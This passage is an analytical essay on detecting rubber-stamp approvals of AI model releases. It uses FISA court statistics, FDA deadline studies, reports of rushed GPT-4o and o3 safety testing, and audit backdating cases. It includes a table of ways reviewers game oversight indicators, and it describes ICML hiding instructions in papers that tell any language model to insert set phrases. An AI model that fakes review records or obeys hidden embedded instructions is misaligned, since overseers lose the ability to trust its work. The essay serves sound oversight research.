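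Clarke's premises fit release committees less well than they fit the surveillance court. A frontier model often raises a question that no committee has faced before, while a former judge told Congress that novel legal questions reached the surveillance court only "once in a very great while". Evaluators can't easily predict how a committee will answer a new question. They also have a stronger reason to submit a doubtful case, because the company has already paid to train the model. If a committee keeps approving everything after it gets new members or its first model with a new kind of risk, selection becomes a less convincing explanation. Selection could still explain the approvals, though, because colleagues in the same building can learn the committee's view informally.

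### What a quarter of applications changed can prove

In October 2013, Walton reported that 24.4% of the matters submitted over three months had changed substantively because of the court, either in the information the government provided or in the powers it received. The annual statistics had left out this figure, which did not count corrections of typing errors.

The formal record contained far fewer changes. *On the FISA Court and "Rubber Stamping"* (Lin, 2015) reports that the government made 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance in 2013, and that the court denied none and modified 34, or about 2%. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of request, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the court's influence came through informal contact. Lin expected this, reasoning that an official whose performance review mentions refusals would try out drafts on the court's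 staff first.

Brenner wrote that the court "bounces" a quarter of applications, which goes too far, because some of the changes may have only added one fact that the government was happy to supply. Walton himself warned that it can be "a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it. The law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO that the data were "practically useless without a deeper sense of the nature of the push back". The court could have answered this objection by sorting its changes into types, as an analyst of an AI release review would.

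Frequent contact between reviewers and applicants is ambiguous. The court's staff sometimes met government lawyers two or three times a week, and Abramson, in *FISA Court*, asked whether this was rigorous oversight or made the judges more likely to approve applications. It could be both, because someone who has spent a week helping to fix an application may find it harder to reject. A committee member who comments on every draft of a safety report may have the same difficulty.

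Despite these doubts, the 24.4% is much better evidence than the 99.97%. The court, which had an interest in a high number, supplied the figure, but even half that rate would be unlikely if judges and staff never looked at the content. The remaining three-quarters went through unchanged, and the figures don't show whether that was because the applications were good or because nobody read them.

### Errors in applications the court had approved

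Better evidence about those applications came from people who checked them against their sources. The FBI's Woods Procedures require an agent to keep a file with a document supporting every fact in an application. A supervisor must then review the file and sign a form confirming that the support is there. The bureau adopted the procedures in 2001, after the judges, who evidently cared about accuracy at that point, had complained about errors in 75 applications.

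Horowitz (2020), the Justice Department's Inspector General, reported a test of the rule in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*. His staff examined 29 applications about Americans from eight FBI offices, all of which the court had approved. The FBI couldn't find the original files for four. The staff found apparent errors or inadequately supported facts in all of the other 25, with an average of about 20 such issues per application and about 65 in the worst. Horowitz didn't judge whether any of them would have changed the court's decision, and his staff selected the sample by judgement, not at random.

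The FBI and the Justice Department then did their own check, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021). They reported 209 errors to the court, in 27 of the 29 applications. They considered four of the errors material, meaning relevant to whether the government had met the legal standard. In one, the application stated that a target had expressed support for an organization, but left out evidence that the target had said so only to provoke a reaction from law enforcement. The Department concluded that none of the 209 errors had undermined the court's decisions. This conclusion deserves some caution because the Department was judging its own applications, but many of the errors were trivial, such as a wrong date.

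The errors don't show that the judges were rubber-stamping, because the judges saw only the applications and not the files behind them. A judge could have read an application carefully and based the decision entirely on its content without noticing that a statement in it was false. A release committee that reads a summary of test results is in the same position unless somebody compares the summary with the raw logs.

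The supervisors did have the files and were supposed to confirm that every fact had support, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the files generally contained no evidence of a thorough review. Supervisors should have caught many of the errors by opening the file. The suspicion of a rubber stamp is much stronger here, and the court's much-debated approval rate did not reveal it. An AI developer has similar sign-offs below the final approval, such as a team leader's confirmation that the evaluators ran every test as described.

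The rule requires agents to check old facts again whenever they renew an application. Some told Horowitz's staff that they had checked only the new facts because they had verified the rest the first time. In one case, errors in the first application carried over into every renewal. A safety report that reuses most of its text from the previous model's report could repeat an old mistake in the same way, while reviewers reasonably concentrate on the new pages.

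### Twelve approvals in a row

An observer who knows only that a committee has approved twelve submissions out of twelve can still calculate how strongly that record suggests a rubber stamp. Like the earlier calculation for a single approval, this one assumes that careful reviewers catch 80% of bad submissions and never refuse a good one. If a share *b* of submissions is bad, careful reviewers approve all twelve with probability (1 − 0.8*b*)¹². A rubber-stamp committee always approves all twelve, so the likelihood ratio in favor of a rubber stamp is 1/(1 − 0.8*b*)¹².

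The last column below assumes that the observer initially put the chance of a rubber stamp at 30%:

| Share of submissions that are bad | Chance that careful reviewers approve all twelve | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a rubber stamp afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 61% | 1.6 | 41% |
| 10% | 37% | 2.7 | 54% |
| 20% | 12% | 8.1 | 78% |
| 30% | 4% | 27 | 92% |

The same twelve approvals can therefore be almost meaningless or quite damning, depending on how many of the models were dangerous. Two people who disagree about whether a committee is a rubber stamp may agree completely about its record and differ only about that number. This is why the doubts Mills reported among staff matter. If the staff are right about a large share of upcoming models, the committee will find it hard to justify approving all of the next twelve.

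But *b* is the share of submissions to a *careful* committee that would be bad, and the selection effect can make it far lower than the share of bad models. Suppose 30% of a company's models start out too dangerous to release, and the company drops or fixes five-sixths of those before submission because it fears the committee would reject them. About 5% of submissions are then bad, and the top row of the table applies. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra might be an example of this filtering. To use the bottom row, a critic needs evidence that bad models reach the committee, such as serious faults that outsiders found soon after release.

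The calculation also assumes that careful reviewers never refuse a good submission, which may understate the probability of a rubber stamp. Real reviewers sometimes refuse good submissions as well as approve bad ones. If careful reviewers refused one good submission in twenty, and 5% of submissions were bad, they would approve all twelve only 33% of the time. The estimated probability of a rubber stamp would then be 56% instead of 41%. The calculation also treats the twelve submissions as independent. If they are all small updates of one sound model, the twelve approvals provide little more evidence than a single approval.

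The invented committee above eventually approved all twelve models, but it had first deferred four of them. Unless someone staged those deferrals, the twelve approvals are no longer a reason for suspicion. The formula should therefore use first-round outcomes, not final ones.

### What zero refusals leaves open

A record without refusals doesn't mean that the true refusal rate is zero. If a committee refuses submissions at a rate *r*, it gets through *n* of them without a refusal with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly set this equal to 5% and solve for *r*, which gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

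*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a committee has approved all twelve submissions it has received, the 95% upper confidence limit on its refusal rate is 22%, so it could still be refusing more than a fifth of submissions in the long run. For a larger number of approvals, *n*, the limit is approximately 3/*n*. A careful committee that catches 80% of bad submissions, when 5% of submissions are bad, refuses only 4% of what it receives. Ruling out that rate would take 74 approvals in a row, or more than 18 years for a developer that ships four major models a year.

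In the Justice Department's view, none of the 29 surveillance applications had deserved refusal. By the same formula, even if the Department was right about all 29 and they had been a random sample, up to about 10% of all applications could have been bad enough to refuse.

Reviewers may also become worse at catching bad submissions when those submissions are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a target, as in airport luggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who almost never find a target seem to stop looking sooner.

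These percentages shouldn't go into a calculation about AI releases, because searching a picture takes seconds and reading a safety case takes hours. The direction of the effect is still plausible for a committee, because a reviewer who has approved eleven sound models will probably expect the twelfth to be sound too. If that habit cut the share of bad submissions that reviewers catch from 80% to 50%, the committee would let through 2.5 times as many of them. The decline would be hard to detect from the approval count, because with 5% bad submissions, the chance of twelve approvals in a row would only rise from 61% to 74%.

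## When approval comes relative to the launch

The dates around a single approval can be informative immediately, whereas a developer that ships four models a year may need decades to build up a meaningful approval rate. If a committee signs on Wednesday and the last safety test finishes on Friday, the result of that test can't have influenced the decision, however long the committee spent reading.

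### Eight dates and two intervals

An analyst needs these dates, with the hour where the record has it:

| Date | Where to look | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch date fixed | Emails, event bookings, reserved computing capacity | Teams have a target long before anyone makes it firm |
| Launch announced | Press release, messages to customers | Favored customers hear earlier |
| Model final | Version history | Late training changes the model after the tests |
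| Last test result | Test logs | The report's summary has a different date |
| Final submission | Version history of the file | Someone adds an appendix later |
| Review opened | Access log | Reviewers have already seen drafts |
| Approval | Signed decision | The secretary writes the minutes days afterwards |
| Release | Deployment log | Staff or selected customers already use the model |

The date when the company settled on a launch date is the hardest to establish, and the other dates are difficult to interpret without it. Companies usually launch soon after approval, so a gap of one day may only mean that everything else was ready. The same gap is more worrying if the company chose the launch date a month earlier, because the reviewers then knew what a refusal would disrupt. Executives may describe such a date as provisional, so commitments that cost money to undo, such as an advertising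 contract, are better evidence of when it became firm.

Two intervals summarize the sequence:

time to judge = approval − (last test result or final submission, whichever came later)

time to act = release − approval

The time to judge is only an upper bound on how long the reviewers considered the complete evidence, just as the time a file stays open is for how long someone read it.

The time to act is the time the company would have had left to change its plans if the committee had refused. Whether that was enough depends on how hard the launch was to stop. An hour is enough if stopping it means leaving a switch off, but it takes much longer if customers have already rebuilt their products around the new model. Late refusals do happen, as when OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before a planned launch, but they are expensive, and reviewers who know this have a reason not to look too hard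 for problems.

### Why order matters more than length

Approval before the evidence is complete is the strongest single sign of a rubber stamp that dates can provide. A committee that approves a release before a test result exists would have given the same approval whatever the result turned out to be, so its approval was a rubber stamp with respect to that test, even if it studied everything else carefully. An analyst can check the order of events without knowing how long a review should take. Calling an interval too short does require knowing how long a careful reviewer needs, and there are no good measurements of that for AI releases.

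A conditional approval is the main exception. Suppose a committee writes that the company may launch once a named person confirms that a repeated virology test scored below 35%. The launch still depends on the result, even though the committee signed before the test. An approval that only mentions that testing "is ongoing" doesn't qualify, because it doesn't make the launch depend on the result.

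Clerical details can also make a normal sequence look bad. A test server that uses universal time might log a result at 1 a.m. on Wednesday, when it is 6 p.m. on Tuesday in San Francisco in summer. If the committee there approved the release at 7 p.m. on Tuesday, it had already had the result for an hour, but the dates alone suggest that it approved a day early. Someone can also backdate an approval to make a bad sequence look normal, so the analyst should take the time from the system's log, not the signature page.

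Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of rubber stamps come before the last important result, compared with 2% of substantive reviews (mostly because of muddled records). The likelihood ratio is then 15. If one approval in twenty is a rubber stamp, an approval dated before that result raises the probability of a rubber stamp from 5% to about 44%. An approval dated after it lowers the probability only to 3.6%, because an inattentive committee can easily wait for the last test and then ignore it.

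### Six hours of review in two different orders

Two invented companies each plan to launch a model on June 18. Reviewers at both companies spend six hours with the file.

| Event | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch date fixed | June 1 | June 1 |
| First version submitted, review opened | June 8 | June 8 |
| Last test result | June 10 | June 12 |
| Final submission | June 11 | June 15 |
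| Approval | June 12 | June 10 |
| Launch announced | June 16 | June 16 |
| Release | June 18 | June 18 |
| **Time to judge** | **1 day** | **−5 days** |
| **Time to act** | **6 days** | **8 days** |

The last test repeats the virology questions on a version of the model that doesn't refuse to answer. The score is 36% at both companies, just above the 35% at which they require stronger safeguards.

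Company A's committee sees the score before it decides. It approves the release on the condition that the company adds a filter before launch, and the engineers have six days to build one. Company B's committee has already approved the release when the score arrives. Someone there has to notice that 36% is over the threshold and then persuade busy people to reopen the decision. If nobody does, the model ships without the filter.

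Only the negative time to judge reveals the problem with Company B's approval. Its reviewers spent the same number of hours on the file as the other company's, and it had two more days to act on a refusal. If the score had been 31%, the two companies might have shipped identical models, but Company B would still have approved its model without knowing the test result.

If Company B's log shows that the committee reopened the decision on June 15 and signed again on June 16, the analyst should use the second signature, which gives a time to judge of one day and a time to act of two days. It would still be worth checking whether the committee discussed the new score or only confirmed its earlier decision.

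### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Most evidence about approvals under time pressure comes from drug regulation. Until 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act then let the agency collect fees from drug companies in return for faster reviews. The FDA had to finish nine out of ten reviews within six months for "priority" drugs (those that promise a significant improvement on existing treatments) and twelve months for standard ones. Congress's 1997 renewal of the program led to a ten-month deadline for standard drugs. If the agency missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in funding for staff.

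Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), examined 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the agency would approve a drug it had not yet approved. Under the six-month deadline, that chance in month six was about 17 times what it had been in the same month before the deadlines existed. In month four it was only about twice as high. (The paper describes its baseline differently, but the figures for the two periods are exact reciprocals of each other, which fits this reading.)

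The clearest evidence that the deadline caused the pile-up is that the peak for standard drugs moved when the deadline did. When the deadline went from twelve months to ten, approval in month ten became about 19 times as likely, and approval in month twelve became about a third as likely. The drop after a deadline is less clear. Priority drugs were still about 11 times as likely to be approved in month seven, after their deadline, as they had been before 1992, so some of the change may reflect faster reviews overall rather than a last-minute rush.

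Carpenter and colleagues then asked whether drugs approved in a hurry caused more trouble. They took 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007 and compared those approved in the deadline month or the month before it with those approved at any other time. The 95% intervals below follow from the paper's standard errors:

| What happened after approval | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawal from the market for safety reasons | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
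| New black-box warning (the most serious kind on a US label) | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Discontinuation of a dosage form | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Drugs approved just before the deadline also drew about 1.7 times as many safety alerts (interval 1.1 to 2.6), in a smaller sample of 247 drugs approved since 1996.

The paper's text treats the odds ratio as how many times more likely a withdrawal is, which slightly overstates the difference. If 3% of the other drugs eventually left the market for safety reasons, an odds ratio of 6.9 would put the figure for deadline drugs at about 18%, or six times the rate. The width of the interval matters more. Because very few drugs are ever withdrawn, it ranges from a moderate increase to an enormous one, so the study is much better evidence that a deadline effect exists than of how large it is.

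Difficult drugs might take longer to review and also cause more problems later, whatever the deadline. The researchers therefore controlled for the disease, the company's experience, the year of submission, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and whether the drug had priority. They also repeated the analysis on matched groups of similar drugs and with time windows other than two months, and the results were in the same direction. These checks don't rule out a difference between the drugs that the FDA's reviewers could see and the researchers couldn't.

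*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), an earlier paper by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, had started a public dispute. Nardinelli and other FDA officials challenged it in print the same year. Arguments about individual dates and outcomes matter because there were so few withdrawals that reclassifying a handful of drugs could noticeably change the estimate. The 2012 study covers a longer period, and adding back five drugs with some missing data made no real difference. But Carpenter co-wrote both papers, so an independent team's reconstruction of the dates would be more convincing than another analysis by the same group.

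The study also doesn't settle whether the deadline led the FDA to approve drugs it should have refused, because it includes only approved drugs. The agency doesn't consistently publish data on the others. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happened at the end of the process, when the agency settles the label and consults outside advisers. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff raised concerns about rushed labels. The researchers also found that drugs were less likely to go before an advisory committee once the deadlines existed. Drugs approved just before a deadline were even less likely to do so, but that further drop was statistically significant in only one of the researchers' two models.

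If they are right, the FDA may have been right to approve many of these drugs but written the warnings badly. A hurried AI committee could likewise approve a model that deserves release but attach a filter nobody has tested properly or a restriction too vague to enforce. An analyst who finds a hurried approval should therefore read its conditions first.

### Month-ends, holidays and quotas

Reviewers also hurry without a legal deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals in several countries surge in December, at the end of the month and before major holidays. Drugs approved at those times later had more reports of serious side effects. The paper suggests that regulators want to finish pending work before these dates. This pattern is harder to blame on difficult cases than the FDA pattern is, since there is no obvious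 reason for dangerous drugs to reach the end of a review just before a holiday.

Patent examiners must complete a set amount of work each period. In *Procrastination in the Workplace* (2016), Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners finish nearly half of their first substantive reports immediately before a deadline. The main harm they identified was delay, not bad patents, because examiners had to repair their rushed reports in later rounds.

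A release approval is usually the last review before the public gets the model. Mistakes in that review can be fixed only in the time left before launch, so a rushed approval three weeks ahead is less dangerous than an equally rushed one the night before.

These findings apply only partly to AI releases, because an AI developer can change its launch date at will, while the FDA can't move its deadlines. Being able to delay the launch should reduce the pressure on reviewers, but the person who could give them another week may be the one who most wants to launch.

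### GPT-4o and the launch party

The best-known account of a company setting an AI launch date before it had the evidence is about GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. According to a Washington Post article republished by the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders set the date, and the company invited employees to a launch party before safety testing had begun. The testers then fitted the evaluations for catastrophic risks into a single week. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

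OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of its preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, said that a week had been enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed" and this was "just not the best way to do it". The company said it would allow more time in future.

The party invitations are the most memorable detail but probably the weakest evidence, because a company with an excellent review would plan parties too. Someone has to book a venue in advance, and even many of the employees dismayed by the process expected the model to pass.

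A more important sign is that the preparedness team, which was responsible for the evidence, warned the Safety Advisory Group in advance that it would have only limited time to analyze the results. The article doesn't give the date of the approval, so an outsider can't calculate either interval.

On the other hand, the preparedness team had agreed on a "fallback plan" with the company's leaders in April. If the evaluations found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also practised the tests for a few weeks beforehand and had human evaluators on standby in several cities. On paper at least, the decision depended on the test results, because a bad result would have changed which model the public received. The plan also made it easier to refuse approval, since the launch date wouldn't have had to move. A fallback plan is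 a good idea for any developer with a fixed launch date, provided that the older version is safe and that someone has defined "alarming" before the results come in.

OpenAI did delay part of the model's release for safety testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reports that the company postponed the voice functions to the autumn because the tests were still under way.

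### Days of testing instead of months

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing times further. Eight people familiar with the testing said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models, as summarized in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* contrasts this with the six months available for GPT-4 in 2023, and quotes a current tester who thought the company should be getting more cautious, not less.

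The contrast is a little misleading, because GPT-4o was tested for only a single week in 2024. Testing time had therefore fallen well before the 2025 reports, at least for catastrophic risk. The time to judge is also how long the approvers had with the results, rather than how long testing took. A company could test for six months and approve within an hour of the last result, or test for four days and then give the committee two weeks to study the results.

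Short testing still limits what the committee can know. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* repeats a claim that some of GPT-4's dangers came to light only two months into testing. A one-week test using the methods of that time would have missed them, and the committee could not have found them by reading the results carefully. OpenAI answered that its methods had improved. The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development security tests come under pressure* reports that Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said automated tests had allowed a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is plausible for multiple-choice questions, which a computer can mark in minutes, but less so for open-ended attempts to make a model misbehave, because people need time to think of new approaches.

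METR made a similar complaint about o3, another OpenAI model from that spring. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* reports that METR said it had "relatively little time" to test o3, and less than it had for the earlier o1. OpenAI denied that it had compromised on safety.

The 2025 reports also raised a problem that most timelines would miss, which is that testers often received "checkpoints" (versions saved during training) that the company then developed further. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* lists a "near-final checkpoint" among the versions tested and warns that exact results for the model in use may vary.

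If the model changes after the last test, the evidence is incomplete even when every date seems to be in order, so the list of dates includes the day the model became final. A developer can address this with little effort by repeating its quickest automated tests on the final version and comparing the scores with those of the checkpoint it tested earlier. If the scores match, the slower tests probably still apply. If the record contains no such comparison, the committee relied on the developers' word that the late changes didn't matter.

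### Twelve launches in three and a half years

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports until he resigned in the autumn of 2026. In an essay for The Atlantic on October 3, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and doesn't take the care he thinks necessary. According to The Business Times' *'Time for trial and error is over'*, he spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its preparedness framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches.

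Even if the launches were spread evenly over his whole time there, that is one every three and a half months. Staff who finish one report would soon have to start the next, and a delay to one review would leave less time for another. Robinson wants developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with "careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He blames a culture that begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise" (quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*).

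OpenAI responded that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it will "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also said it was expanding its work with outside evaluators. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra supports its claim that it will hold models back.

Robinson's testimony deserves weight because he saw 12 of these files being put together, and few outsiders have seen one. But his complaint is about pace and culture in general and doesn't establish that any particular approval came too early. People who resign in protest are also more critical than colleagues who stay. OpenAI could narrow the disagreement fairly easily by publishing, for each of the 12 launches, when it fixed the launch date, when the last result arrived, when the approval came, and whether the review moved the launch. If reviews moved several launches,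 Robinson's description of a sprint would need some qualification. If they moved none, the company would have to explain why every review finished on time.

### Innocent reasons for an early approval

Some decisions are quick because they are easy. If a developer makes a model cheaper to run and changes nothing else, the committee may reasonably approve it an hour after the test results arrive. The analyst should check that someone classified the release as routine before the review began, and compare the time to judge with that of other routine releases. An easy case is a poor explanation for a negative interval, where approval comes before the last test result, because if that test was worth running, the committee could have waited for it.

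Reviewers may also follow a model throughout its development. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes a practice dating back to GPT-4 of letting independent evaluators test early checkpoints before deployment. An internal reviewer who sees each result as it comes in has little left to read at the end. The analyst should record when such a reviewer first saw each important result and measure the time available for judgment from the last of those dates.

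Early access doesn't help with a result that arrives late, though. If a reviewer has nine of ten results and the tenth arrives the evening before launch, they have one evening to judge it and may already have made up their mind. An analyst can look for earlier cases in which a late result changed the same reviewer's view.

A staged release is the strongest defence of an approval with gaps in the evidence. For example, a committee might let 200 selected customers use a model while two tests are still running, and plan to decide on wider access afterwards. The approval covers only the first stage, so each stage needs its own row of dates. The defence fails if the wider release follows automatically, or if the company announces the wider release date before the remaining results are in.

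It also fails if the company can't reverse the first stage. A company can shut off a model that runs on its own servers, although it can't undo what customers have already done with it. Once the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), others can keep copies, and the company can't get them back. The committee should therefore have all the evidence before it approves a release of weights, even if it would accept two missing tests for a trial with 200 customers.

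## How the indicators are gamed and which tests are harder to fake

Someone who never reads the file can still produce good values for every indicator described so far, usually at little cost:

| Indicator | How someone inflates it | Cost | Trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review time | Leaves the file open over lunch | None | Hours open with almost no scrolling |
| Questions | Pads comments or has a language model write them | Minutes | Text pasted in one go, questions the file already answers |
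| Changes | Has the submitter plant a flaw for reviewers to "fix" | An hour and an accomplice | An earlier draft without the flaw |
| Conditions | Requires what the developer already does | None | The same commitment in an older plan |
| Rejections | Refuses a minor release that nobody needs | A small delay | A product team that had already lost interest |
| Dates | Backdates the signature | Seconds | A server log with a different time |
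| Order of events | Approves early and completes the evidence later | Several people's silence | Files created after the approval |

Planting a flaw or completing the evidence afterwards takes at least two people, any of whom may later talk about it, while the other methods need only one. A token rejection is the hardest to recognize from the documents because the refusal is real and the reasons may be sound. The analyst can ask how much expected revenue and how many months of work the company lost, and how many customers it disappointed. If these effects were negligible, the rejection is weak evidence that the committee would stop a major launch.

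### Longer reviews look better

Padding works partly because readers reward it. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. They lengthened ten reviews without adding anything useful, for example by repeating the summary in other sections and copying in the abstract of the paper under review. The average length rose from 268 words to 755. They then randomly assigned either an original or a padded review to each of 458 reviewers from the conference, none of whom had seen these reviews before.

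The evaluators rated the padded versions 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale, though the abstract gives the difference as "nearly 0.5". Padding raised scores most for whether the review covered everything it should, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, although the padded reviews covered nothing new. People who supervise other reviewers at the conference also rated the padded versions higher, by 0.39 points.

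A director who skims a comment log will therefore tend to overrate a wordy committee. Coding each question separately, as described earlier, helps somewhat because a repeated summary contains no new question. Asking submitters to rate the reviewers would make the assessment worse. In the same study, authors scored reviews that recommended rejecting their paper 1.4 points lower than reviews that recommended accepting it, after controls for length and quality.

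Human ratings still have some value, though. Goldberg and colleagues cite an older study in which researchers sent reviewers a fictitious manuscript with known flaws and asked editors to rate the reviews. The ratings were somewhat correlated with the number of flaws each reviewer reported.

### Machine-written reviews at ICML and ICLR

A language model can write specific questions, not just padding, so specificity has become easier to fake. ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, let reviewers choose between a policy that banned language models entirely and one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing prose, according to AI Productivity. To catch violators among the reviewers who had accepted the ban, the organizers hid instructions in the papers, invisible to a human reader, that told any language model to include certain phrases in its review.

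*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because reviewers linked to them had broken the rules on LLM use. One version of the post puts the number of these reviewers at 398, and another puts it at 506. Intelligibberish's *ICML Rejects 497 Papers After Catching Reviewers Using AI Through Hidden Watermarks* may explain the difference, since it reports that 506 reviewers broke the ban and that the rejected papers belonged to 398 of them. There were 795 offending reviews, about 1% of the total, and a person checked every flagged review before ICML acted.

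The 1% is a minimum for machine-written reviews at ICML. The trap caught only people who had accepted the ban and then gave a model the paper with its hidden text intact, and it didn't work every time. According to AI Productivity, an outside analysis estimated that 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026 were machine-written. That figure is uncertain because it comes second-hand and software that detects machine writing makes mistakes. It also doesn't measure cheating, because ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models, though it required them to disclose the use and held them responsible for the output.

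An approver at an AI developer could paste a safety report into the company's model and get twenty pointed questions within a minute. The model's usage logs may contain the request, and the comment system may show that all twenty questions were pasted in at once. Neither record proves that the approver didn't read the report, since a diligent reader might use a model to tidy up notes. An approver who wrote the questions should be able to explain what answers they were hoping for.

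### Altered clocks at Deloitte Canada

Dates are easier to check than prose, but only if the person who signs can't choose them. Until November 2016, auditors at Deloitte could choose the date beside their signature on a working paper, the record of one step in an audit. The firm then changed the software to take the date from the user's computer, and some auditors began changing their computers' clocks.

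The *Settlement Agreement* between Deloitte and CPA Ontario, the province's accounting regulator, records 930 backdated sign-offs in at least 39 audits. At least 35 people took part, including partners and quality reviewers. They did more than half of the backdating after Deloitte had issued its report on the client's accounts, giving the papers a date before the report. An AI developer's staff would be doing the same if they finished a safety file after the launch and dated it to the week before.

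Some auditors also deleted and replaced signatures so that the reviewer would appear to have signed after the person who did the work, according to an order by the US audit regulator that Compliance Week quotes. A record with every date in the correct order may therefore have been edited.

Staff at Deloitte's national office realized in 2016 that auditors could backdate by changing their clocks, and concluded that they could neither detect nor prevent it. They decided against telling auditors that it was forbidden, because a warning would draw attention to the method. In February 2018 a partner raised concerns about the practice, and by early March the firm had blocked access to the clock settings. At least one partner still found a way to backdate until May.

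The 930 sign-offs are a minimum, because Deloitte's own investigation could find only some of the backdating. The computers' event logs went back six months at most, so most of the cases came from a search of about 83,000 emails, which could find only backdating that somebody had mentioned in writing. Deloitte reported 25 people to the regulator, whose investigators found 35.

CPA Ontario (2023) announced that Deloitte had paid C$1.59 million in fines and costs. Five current and former partners later had to pay C$40,000 each, according to Canadian Accountant's *CPA Ontario fines Deloitte Canada partners over backdating of audit working papers* (2024).

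### An audit firm that copied its reviews

The record was false on a much larger scale at BF Borgers, an American audit firm. The SEC (2024), the US securities regulator, found that staff had copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and presented them as new. The papers described planning meetings that never took place and approvals that the partner and a second reviewer never gave. The firm's work was used in filings by 369 clients, and at least 75% of those filings relied on audits or reviews that broke professional standards. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

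According to Securities Lawyer 101's *SEC Permanently Bans BF Borgers and Its Owner Benjamin Borgers*, one employee signed separately for the auditor, the partner and the quality reviewer, using usernames that Borgers provided. The three signatures appeared within seconds of one another.

These files would have passed a checklist because they had meetings, two levels of review and all the right signatures. An analyst with the system's records could have noticed the gaps of a few seconds, or compared the papers with the previous year's. Some copying is normal in a safety report, but it is much harder to excuse in the reviewers' own comments and minutes, which should describe the current review.

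The clients had little chance of catching this. Debevoise's *SEC Charges Now Suspended Audit Firm BF Borgers* (2024) notes that all the evidence in the regulator's order came from internal records that audit clients don't ordinarily see. Outsiders who read only an AI developer's published safety report are in the same position.

### Faking and drift

Borgers's staff knew that the records were false. People can also spoil an indicator without lying, because they know that someone is watching it. If a director announces that she will look at how many questions each reviewer asks, a virologist who used to spend an hour on one difficult question may write six easy ones instead. The log is accurate, but the count is now a worse guide to the quality of the review. This is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once it becomes a target.

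Some of this drift is harmless. Reviewers who know the company logs reading time may read on screen instead of on paper, which makes the log more accurate.

Deloitte argued that its auditors' conduct was closer to drift than to fraud. It concluded that they had "tried to do the right thing but in the wrong way", because they wanted the signature date to show when they had really done the work. That was probably true of some of them. But the regulator's investigators found that many of the chosen dates did not match the days when auditors had finished the work. Auditors also admitted wanting to avoid the inconvenience of adding a note to explain a late signature. The regulator thought Deloitte should have been more sceptical of its own staff.

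Faking tends to leave contradictions between records, such as a signature dated Monday in a file created on Thursday. Drift doesn't, so an analyst has to detect it by comparing the indicator with something harder to influence. If the number of questions doubles after the director's announcement but the reviewers find no more defects than before, the extra questions were probably asked for the director's benefit. A company can discipline someone who backdates a signature, but punishing the virologist would be unfair because she did what the measure rewarded, so the director should change the measure instead.

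### A fake medical device and three ethics boards

The best-known undercover test of reviewers took place in American medical research. Congress wanted to know whether research ethics boards were rubber-stamping studies, so its investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), invented a company, a researcher and a medical device. Kutz (2009) reported the results to a House subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*.

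The device was a gel to help women heal after surgery. According to the hearing transcript, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), surgeons were to pour a liter of it into the patient's abdomen. The study plan gave the active ingredient as 2.5% of the product and didn't identify the rest. The investigators had modelled the plan on a real high-risk study of a product that the authorities had withdrawn after deaths and infections. They also forged a medical license and a résumé for the researcher.

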